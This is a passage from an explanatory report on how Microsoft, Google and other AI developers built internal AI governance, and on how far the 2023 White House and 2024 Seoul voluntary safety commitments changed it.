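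### Microsoft's committee, office and standard

Microsoft set up its first AI governance body, the Aether committee (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research), in 2017, before it published its AI principles. The committee's role was to advise senior executives on difficult cases. In January 2018 the company published six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The principles did not identify any product that Microsoft would refuse to build. Aether could only advise, but executives sometimes listened. Eric Horvitz, one of its leaders, said in April 2018 that Microsoft had cut off significant sales because of the committee's work, though he did not name the customers.

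In 2019, Microsoft set up the Office of Responsible AI, a permanent team that writes internal rules and oversees reviews. It also wrote the first Responsible AI Standard, which turns the principles into requirements for product teams. When it released the second version in June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features of its face analysis service meant to infer a person's emotions, gender or age, and gave the new Standard as a reason. It was probably not the only reason, since scientists had been criticising emotion recognition for years.

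Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company has since changed its Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and later guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Over the past year it has redesigned the whole Standard, consulting more than 80 employees from over 30 teams. Core requirements now apply to every AI model, platform and application. Others apply only in particular situations, such as when a chatbot remembers its users and could encourage emotional dependence, or when a model falls under the company's frontier safety framework.

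### How Microsoft reviews high-risk uses

Microsoft's product teams must report any "sensitive use" to its Office of Responsible AI and then take additional governance steps, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A use is sensitive if the system's foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A system that decides which patients get care first would qualify, as would cameras that could discourage people from attending a protest.

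The office has handled more than 1,900 of these cases since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 per cent of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. In 2024, 77 per cent of cases concerned generative AI, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

A broader review covers generative AI products and features. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and an automated system then selects the requirements that fit the product's level of risk. Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 of these reviews in the same twelve months, or about ten every working day, so most must be fairly routine. The totals don't show how many reviews led to a refusal or redesign, so they are good evidence that people use the procedure but weak evidence that it can stop a launch.

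Microsoft also disclosed in its first transparency report, in 2024, that its "responsible AI community" had just over 400 people at the end of 2023, up from 350 six months earlier. Many of them had other duties too. In May 2023, when the total was nearly 350, the company's president, Brad Smith, said that 129 of them worked on responsible AI full-time.

Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead a Responsible AI Council of senior managers that meets every quarter. Below it, "champions" in the product groups help their colleagues apply the Standard. The programme's leaders also report regularly to a board committee. In the three lines model, the product teams and their champions are the first line and the Office of Responsible AI is the second.

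### The team that Microsoft closed

In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the principles as they developed products. The team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft dismissed them during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

Platformer had a recording of the reorganisation meeting, in which a corporate vice president told staff that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The team had also warned that an image generator could hurt artists by imitating their styles. Former members said Microsoft began testing the tool in some countries without adopting their suggestions, but Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the concerns.

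Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and said it was adding responsible AI staff in other teams. Its headcount grew later that year, so the closure was not a general retreat. But the company had lost people who could object early, when designs are still easy to change. Scott's position also shows that executive backing can both strengthen and weaken oversight. As chief technology officer, he gave the council he led real authority, but he was also one of the people pushing for speed.

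### Google's principles after Project Maven

Early in 2018, Google employees learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a letter of protest and some resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI principles. Because Google announced its decision to leave Maven before it published the principles, they do not explain that decision. The obvious cause is the protest, which probably led to the principles as well.

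They began with seven objectives, the first of which was that AI should "be socially beneficial", as Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) restates it. Unlike Microsoft, Google also listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

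By December 2018 Google had a three-level review process. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, a group of senior experts gave advice, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. Google said it had completed more than 100 reviews and held back a general-purpose facial recognition service. It had also declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. But it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have bid anyway.

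Google tried to add external oversight by announcing an advisory council of eight outsiders on 26 March 2019. More than 2,000 employees petitioned for the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days later, on 4 April, and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

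A dispute over the company's ethical AI research team lasted longer. In December 2020 managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said Google had fired her. In February 2021 Google fired the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. The team, a group of internal critics, had lost both its leaders within three months.

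In January 2024 *Wired* reported that Google had split up the responsible innovation team, which did the reviews, and moved most of its staff into the trust and safety department, which deals with abuse of Google's services.

### The end of the weapons and surveillance pledges

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, Google said that it updates its policies "when the need arises". It argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but its new principles do not rule out weapons or surveillance as categories.

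No outsider had to agree to the removal, which also reduced any legal risk to Google from breaking the pledges later.

Google did not abolish its reviews along with the list. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes three main parts:

| Body or process | What it does |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Approves the release of AI models |
| Application launch reviews | Check products built on the models, through central expert risk reviews and several specialised forums |
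| AGI Futures Council | Brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to give advice on the long-term risks and benefits of very capable AI |

Google also has a frontier safety framework, which it used to assess its Gemini 3 model. The company therefore still has a process for approving releases seven years after it set up its first one, which supports the claim that structures can outlast the promise that produced them. But it is now much harder for a reviewer to object to a weapons project than it was in 2019, when the reviewer could cite Google's written pledge not to build weapons. The reviewer would now have to persuade colleagues who want to win the contract that the project breaks a general commitment to human rights.

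### What the staff said

Researchers have interviewed people whose job was to put company AI principles into practice. They kept the companies anonymous, so their findings describe the job in general rather than at Microsoft or Google specifically.

The two best-known studies are now dated. In late 2019 Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official jobs. Most described organisations that acted only when newspapers or regulators pushed them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops in 2022. They had approached more than 150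 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer conducted interviews between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. At the more mature companies, a product had to pass several checkpoints before release, and named people had to approve it.

Product deadlines were the most common obstacle. Ali and colleagues found that product managers controlled the time and money, and that teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training the model. Formal reviews helped, but not always enough. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed a scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures who was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," after joining an important project three months before launch.

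A related problem was that companies judged employees by revenue or user numbers, which do not reflect the harm that an ethics team prevents. An intern told Ali and colleagues about trying to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, but the team never found strong enough evidence. Measuring harm did not guarantee a response either. One company that Ahlawat and colleagues studied built a fairness measure into its standard system for testing product changes, but a participant said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem.

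Executives could strengthen ethics reviews. At one company, staff were "banging on virtual doors" to persuade teams to use an optional review until leaders made it compulsory. Some senior managers read the paperwork closely enough to question whether a team had picked only its best data. Without such support, ethics staff had to rely on persuasion. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews, several groups wanted a veto that commercial considerations could not override.

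Reorganisations especially harmed staff who relied on persuasion, because they broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Some participants in the 2023 study lost their jobs before or after their interviews, and one said that a team's work could be "wiped out overnight". Objecting was also personally risky, and many of Ali and colleagues' participants mentioned Gebru's case. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower, with no protection.

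By 2025, responsible AI jobs had become more secure in some respects. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found that companies had moved since 2023 from improvised work by individual advocates towards specialised roles, oversight boards and required checks. Some employers now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the studies, old and new, reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development.

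Most of this evidence comes from ethics staff describing their own employers. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and those still in their jobs may be more careful. Product managers might describe the same disputes as reasonable trade-offs. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, so this research is better for explaining how a role loses influence than for measuring how often that happens.

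### Separating the principles from other causes

Employee protest can change a company's decisions with or without written principles. Protest ended Google's Maven contract before the company had any AI principles. In February 2019, Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a $480 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets, but Nadella refused, even though Microsoft had published its principles a year earlier. Protests alone rarely produce a process that examines hundreds of products a year, whereas the principles did contribute to permanent governance processes. Microsoft credits its principles with shaping its first Standard, and Google set up its review levels to apply its own.

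Google has published a yearly AI report since 2019, when no government had yet asked it for an AI safety pledge. Nguyen (2024), in *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*, noted that Microsoft's first report came out in 2024 as part of its commitments under a voluntary agreement. So Microsoft began reporting because of a later pledge, even though its own principles already included transparency. Its responsible AI staff also grew in the second half of 2023, after the White House commitments of that July, but Microsoft was then adding generative AI to many of its products and would have needed more reviewers anyway.

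Nearly 30 per cent of Microsoft's latest sensitive-use cases were systems that it built for particular clients, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. Organisations in regulated industries want assurance from their suppliers, and Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes trustworthy AI as good for business. Microsoft would therefore have some reason to offer these clients a review even if it had no AI principles.

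The interviews suggest that the strongest influence is law, including laws that companies expect but that don't yet exist. One participant in the 2023 study said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives. But some teams had to neglect projects on explaining AI decisions or giving users more control, because no law required them. A legal duty also doesn't guarantee a working structure. Deng and colleagues cite studies of finance, hiring and healthcare in which companies made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

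The influence of law at Microsoft is now explicit. The company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while redesigning the Standard, and it published summaries of its training data before a Californian law requiring them took effect. The longer such laws are in force, the harder it will be to tell whether the 2018 principles alone would have kept the reviews going.

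## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary AI commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Microsoft and Google already had their own AI principles, but the new commitments would be more awkward to withdraw because the companies had made them to the White House and alongside their competitors.

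The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, is three pages long. In it the companies agreed to:

1. test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using outside experts as well as their own staff
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of the model
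4. reward outsiders who report flaws in AI systems, usually through "bug bounties"
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

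The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company could launch a slightly weaker model without taking on new duties. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model, which brought in companies that trailed the leaders.

### What the text required inside a company

Most of the text is about models, and very little covers how a company governs itself. It does not mention a responsible executive, a release committee, board oversight, internal audit or a channel for staff concerns. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, but the text only gives outside experts a part in testing models and does not let them examine who decides on a release or what happens when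 a test goes badly.

Three passages concern structure. The companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but the text does not specify what powers the teams should have. The companies also promise an insider-threat programme to catch employees who might steal or leak model weights. This is the most precise of the three, because the programme has to protect the weights as well as a company protects its most valuable trade secrets. Each company has to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards.

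Testing models and paying for reports of flaws also require lasting procedures, so a company that kept those promises properly would probably have had to create some internal structure to carry them out. But it could choose what form that structure took and how much authority it had.

### How the companies scored

The most thorough check on the pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text, and scored all 16 companies. A company earned a point if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had done what the phrase described. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them, compared with about half if they had scored at random. Wang and colleagues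 attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent.

Some averages for single commitments are misleading. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, at 92 per cent, but half of them got full marks because their main models do not produce audio or images. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the paper reports an average of 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. Its detailed table shows 23 per cent because it gives full marks by default to Palantir, which does not train frontier models. Without such automatic points, the companies met about half of the indicators.

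The scores on structure are more uneven:

| Promise | What counted as proof | Companies credited |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | The company names such a team and shows that it has resources or authority | 2 (Google and Inflection) |
| Run an insider-threat programme | The programme covers the company's AI models or services | 1 (Anthropic), plus Palantir by default |
| Establish or join a forum | The forum develops standards for frontier AI safety | 16 |
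| Use a forum that shares information on risks | The forum shares sensitive information and restricts who can see it | 7 |

All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency had set up. A company can join the consortium without changing how it approves models. There is almost no public evidence that the companies kept the two promises that required internal changes.

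Google earned its point on trust and safety because its team carried out ethics reviews and impact assessments before launches. Inflection earned one because a policy it published in 2023 authorised its safety team to block malicious users and add safeguards. Both are signs that the teams had authority, at least on paper. But Google had run reviews under its AI principles since 2018, so its point is poor evidence that the pledge created a governance structure.

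Several of the zero scores may reflect the pledge's wording more than weak governance. The researchers noted Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Cohere's Responsibility Council, but gave no credit for them because the pledge referred to trust and safety teams, which these were not. Using this indicator to measure internal governance would mean ranking Inflection above Microsoft, which is hard to believe given that Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI was already running reviews.

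Anthropic earned its point on insider threats because its safety policy refers to an insider-threat programme. Meta had announced that it intended to set one up but gave no evidence of having done so, and scored zero. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also scored zero, although they may well have such programmes and prefer not to describe them to potential insider threats.

### Why the scores cannot show what the pledge changed

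The study measures disclosure. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the sixth commitment, on reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept a commitment and still scored zero on it.

The points do not show that the pledge caused any of the credited work either, because the study has no scores from before July 2023. Some of that work is clearly older than the pledge. Two of Meta's points, for a climate partnership and a teaching programme, are based on sources from 2022, and one of Salesforce's, for protecting children, is based on a source from 2019.

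Early signatories scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74 per cent and non-members 41 per cent. These are nearly the same comparison, since the Forum's six members at the time were the seven July signatories without Inflection. The six were also the leading developers, so selection could explain both gaps, and the scores don't show that signing early or joining the Forum improved a company's conduct. Inflection signed in July and scored 37 per cent, the same as Stability AI, which signed in September. Forum membership alone earned a company two of the 30 points, which accounts for a little of the difference.

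Wang and colleagues also lean towards selection. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future signatories publish a report on what they did for each commitment, for example after six months, partly to clarify whether the pledge changed what they did. Companies would still be assessing themselves, but the reports would give outsiders dates to check.

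Companies were under other pressures at the same time. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) noted that the pledge came six months after the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The White House's announcement of the pledge, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, also promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. A company that set up a testing team that autumn may therefore have been preparing for binding rules it expected. The White House issued the executive order and a later administration rescinded it, but nobody formally ended the pledge.

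### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest candidate for a structure that the pledge produced. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, five days after they signed the pledge. According to their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), the forum would advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and support uses of AI that benefit society.

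Five days is very little time for four competitors to agree on a new organisation, so they had almost certainly begun planning it before the ceremony. The pledge could still have been a cause. The companies must have seen the text in advance, and knowing they would have to "establish or join a forum" gave them a reason to start early. It is just as possible that they already wanted an industry body and the White House wrote the commitment to fit their plans. The public announcements don't show which explanation is right, though drafts of the pledge or the companies' emails from that spring could.

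All seven of the first signatories made the same pledge, but only four founded the Forum, which suggests that the pledge by itself was not enough to make a company take part. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and Inflection was still not a member at the end of that year.

Confino (2023) reported that when the Forum began, it had yet to establish its advisory board, charter and governance framework. By late October it had an executive director and had published its first technical update, on testing. Its founders and philanthropists had also created an independently administered $10 million fund for safety research. In November 2024 the fund announced its first grants, worth just over $3 million, to 12 recipients.

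The Forum therefore exists in practice, with people, money and some output. But it is outside the companies, and there is no public example of a member delaying or changing a release because of it. Its founding aims did not include inspecting members, which the American nuclear operators' institute does. One aim was to share knowledge with policymakers, and Confino reported a concern that the companies could end up virtually co-writing lax rules for themselves.

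### What the companies said they had built

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done to keep their promises. Their replies are unaudited, and the companies had every reason to include whatever they could. But the replies contain dates, which the scores lack.

Stability AI has the best case. It signed in September 2023, and its reply lists a series of additions over the following year:

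- January 2024: a product integrity team of engineers and operations specialists, to detect and remove users who seek severely harmful material
- March 2024: its first chief information security officer, who went on to build a security team
- April 2024: a content moderation programme
- June 2024: an internal programme for testing its models
- September 2024: an internal policy on responsible AI development.

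These roles, teams and procedures all date from after the signing, and Stability AI presented them as progress on the pledge. The company has some of the best evidence of new structures among the signatories, but its disclosure score in the study was among the lowest, at 37 per cent. It received no points for internal testing, protecting model weights or empowering its safety team.

The pledge is not the only possible explanation for Stability AI's new teams and first head of security. The company also signed an accord on deceptive election content in February 2024 and a set of child-safety commitments in April, and some of the new teams deal with exactly those problems. It was also young, and young companies tend to hire a first head of security at some point as they grow. The pledge might have brought the hire forward by a year or made no difference. Minutes or budget requests that mention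 the pledge would help to show which.

The larger companies' replies are weaker evidence. Schrantz (2025), writing for Amazon, described continued investment "in line with those commitments" but did not name a new committee or post. Schrantz also mentioned that Amazon's cloud business had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, though cloud customers have their own reasons to want such a certificate. Google described its commitments as building on work it began in 2014 and said it had launched a new team to test for content-related risks. Palantir said most of the commitments did not fit its business and pointed to a bug bounty it had run since 2019.

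OpenAI's list included the Safety and Security Committee that its board formed in May 2024. OpenAI placed the committee under the commitment on testing, which does not call for a board committee, and noted that several of its efforts went beyond the pledge's scope. It also listed a grant programme that it had announced in May 2023, two months before it signed the pledge. One activity it described, a Frontier Model Forum working group on how developers could confidentially warn one another about dangerous capabilities, did begin after the pledge and relates closely to it.

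Inflection's answers show that scores based on disclosure can miss a company's practices. It scored no points for protecting model weights, but it told the Brennan Center that it encrypted them and let only staff with additional background checks handle them. It also acknowledged that, eighteen months after promising outside testing, it was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models.

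### The critics' objection

Critics doubted that new programmes had much substance. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, who thought the companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. Fergusson added that even when a company announced it had tested a model thoroughly, outsiders did not know what it had tested for or what it had found.

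It is much easier to establish whether a company has a bug bounty programme than whether the programme covers the problems that matter. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, told Transformer that the commitment was worded so loosely that a bounty could exclude many problems with the models and still arguably comply. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them. OpenAI may have changed its rules between the two assessments, or the assessors may have read them differently.

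The contrast is sharpest on testing, where OpenAI scored 100 per cent. Transformer, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the company had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week in 2024. According to a whistleblower, staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. The score and the report could both be accurate, because the study scored a later model, o1, and one rushed launch does not show that OpenAI always tested this way. But if the whistleblower was right, OpenAI had a testing procedure that could not delay a launch, and no score based on the company's own publications would have revealed this.

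## The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, at the start of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most of the leading American developers signed, as did Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. Unlike the White House text of 2023, this one set a deadline, and each company had to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The companies also made a promise about internal governance, which the White House text had mostly left out.

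### Commitment VI

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policies. One paragraph restates the eight White House commitments, and eight new ones follow, numbered I to VIII.

Commitments I to V describe a method for managing risk. A company assesses its models, decides in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and explains how it will stay below that threshold. For example, it might decide that none of its models may give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model could do this, and no safeguard brought the risk back below the threshold, the company would have to stop, because signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in such a case.

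In Commitment VI, the signatories promise to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks", and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for carrying out the earlier commitments. This comes close to a promise to build a working governance structure.

However, the commitment leaves the design entirely to the company. It does not mention a responsible executive, a release committee, the board of directors, internal audit or a channel for staff concerns, and it does not define what counts as sufficient. A company could arguably comply by writing one sentence that gives the job to "senior leadership". Nobody inspects compliance, and there is no penalty for failing to comply. The UK government's press release for the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), describes the agreement in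 stronger terms, as committing companies to "ensuring accountable governance structures".

Commitment VII partly makes up for this. Companies have to tell the public how they carry out the first six commitments, unless the disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit. They should still share the sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Publishing the job title of the person in charge of safety seems unlikely to fall under either exception. A company that has such a person but doesn't identify them may therefore be keeping Commitment VI, but would have difficulty justifying the omission under Commitment VII.

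### Who published a framework

Three of the 16 companies had already done most of what the pledge asked, so in effect it asked the other 13 to do the same. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released detailed policies before the summit. Google DeepMind had released its policy four days earlier. In the UK press release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the pledge as a step towards wider use of practices like the framework OpenAI had adopted the year before.

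Four more companies joined later. The table sorts all 20 using METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list.

| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| A first framework after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

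Naver and Magic published their safety frameworks in the summer of 2024. Meta followed on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and Microsoft, Amazon and G42 published theirs at around the same time. Cohere's and NVIDIA's were out by March. xAI had only a draft, which it finished on 20 August, six months late. IBM summarised the AI governance it already had, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI running on its own devices, but neither document was about severe risks from frontier models.

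Inflection's failure to publish is the easiest to explain, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before Seoul and it was no longer really a frontier developer. Still, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said in the UK press release that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework at the French summit. Mistral's failure is harder to excuse, since it was still building large models and the French summit took place in its home city. In July 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Mistral and Zhipu still had no public framework. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it had signed a European code that requires companies to give regulators such a document.

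No government appears to have punished a company for missing the deadline to publish its framework. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, notes that the Paris summit focused more on AI's benefits than its risks, which raised doubts about the future of the commitments. A company that came to Paris without a framework could therefore expect less embarrassment than the drafters in Seoul had probably imagined.

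### Did the deadline cause the frameworks?

The best evidence that the pledge had an effect comes from the signatories that published a framework for the first time, because they had no earlier one to relabel. Thirteen of the original signatories had no framework before the pledge, and seven of them published one. The timing is also hard to explain without the pledge, because several large companies with different products and lawyers would not normally finish the same kind of document within about a week of each other.

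The signatories have no good comparison group, because nearly every leading developer outside China signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign, and neither published a framework. But the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, did not publish one either, so the lack of a framework at Alibaba and DeepSeek may have more to do with China than with the pledge. The European Union was also drafting rules at the time under which it would ask developers for similar documents. A company might have written its framework in 2025 without the pledge, although probably not in the first two weeks of February.

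So the deadline very likely produced some documents, or at least brought them forward. Any evidence of the roles and resources in Commitment VI would be in the part of each framework that covers governance.

### What the frameworks contain on governance

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the relevant passages from all 12 frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The table compares Google DeepMind, whose framework predates Seoul, with five first-time publishers, including one smaller signatory, G42. A dash means the framework contains nothing specific about a structure, though the company may still have one.

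| Company | Risk owner | Who approves a release | Board of directors | Internal audit | Channel for staff concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | – | "Appropriate governance function" | – | – | – |
| Meta | – | "A leadership team" | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance | The same officers, or their delegates | Oversight under general company rules | Yes, under general company rules | Yes, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
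| Amazon | – | Senior leadership | – | – | – |
| xAI | Promises to designate owners but names none | – | – | – | Protection for staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats |
| G42 | Four senior managers, as a Frontier AI Governance Board | The same group reviews risk assessments and escalations | – | Yes, to check compliance | Yes, anonymous |

Microsoft has the fullest row, but much of what it lists is older than the pledge. Its framework refers to the company's "existing concern reporting channels" and to its broader corporate procedures, and its Office of Responsible AI dates from 2019. Amazon likewise planned to include its framework in a company-wide programme for responsible AI. At both companies, the Seoul commitments seem to have added a new category of risk to existing governance processes. That may be an improvement, because reviewers who used to look for bias or privacy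 problems now have to ask about biological weapons too, but it is a much smaller change than building a governance structure from nothing.

G42 is the best candidate for a new structure. Its Frontier AI Governance Board is a committee of managers, not the board of directors. Its members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. The committee must review the company's most capable models, investigate reports that someone has broken the framework, and take serious cases to a higher committee of executives. None of its members' titles suggests responsibility for shipping models, so it looks more like a second line than a first. The published documents do not show when it first met or whether it has ever held anything back.

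Other companies gave the decision to people closer to the product. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final say on releases to its chief scientist. At Amazon, when a model crosses a danger threshold, the report goes to the head of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. The advantage is that the people deciding understand the AI model, but in the terms of the three lines model, the builders are helping to judge their own work. Naver, by contrast, gave the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee.

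xAI missed the deadline, and the final version of its safety framework was weaker than the draft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards had disappeared and that "would" had become "may" in many places. The final version also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds. xAI published no report on its tests of the model at release, although it had promised to share such results.

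Meta later improved its framework, and by April 2026 a new version had replaced the anonymous "leadership team" with two named posts. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments and reports, the Chief AI Officer supervises the process, and either can demand more tests or safeguards before a release. This seems to be exactly what Commitment VI calls for. But the change came almost two years after Seoul. By then California had a law requiring large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal governance, and that law is at least as likely as the pledge to have caused the change.

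### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris summit. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and the model's limits. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model was generally available.

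Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. Critics called it meagre, and Google published a fuller version on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They argued that calling a model experimental did not cancel the company's obligations if it was publicly available. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But it told *Time* magazine that the institute had received the model only after the release.

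Google has a defence based on the wording of the commitments. Commitment VII calls for transparency but does not specify how soon after a release it is due. Commitment I requires a company to assess a model before deploying it, which Google said it had done, and to consider the results of outside tests only "as appropriate". The parliamentarians have the stronger argument about the commitments' purpose, since a safety report is more useful to the public before millions of people start using the model than five weeks afterwards.

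The dispute also raises the question of whether anyone at Google was responsible for keeping the Seoul commitments. Such a person should have foreseen the problem and either had the card ready or asked for a delay. Perhaps someone did ask and was overruled, or believed that the commitments did not cover experimental releases. Outsiders could not tell. The public explanation came from the head of product, whose job is to get the model to users.

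Version 2.0 of Google's framework, in force that spring, listed three councils that might review the company's plan when a model reached a danger threshold, but joined them with "and/or", so it was unclear which of them had to act. In September 2025, after a public argument about who was responsible, Google replaced all three names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", as Stelling and colleagues point out.

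Google does have a body that approves models, the Launch Review forum, according to its 2026 progress report. The framework may therefore make Google's governance look weaker than it is. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, with evidence up to June 2026, still could not work out which body, if any, could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.

### How outsiders graded the frameworks

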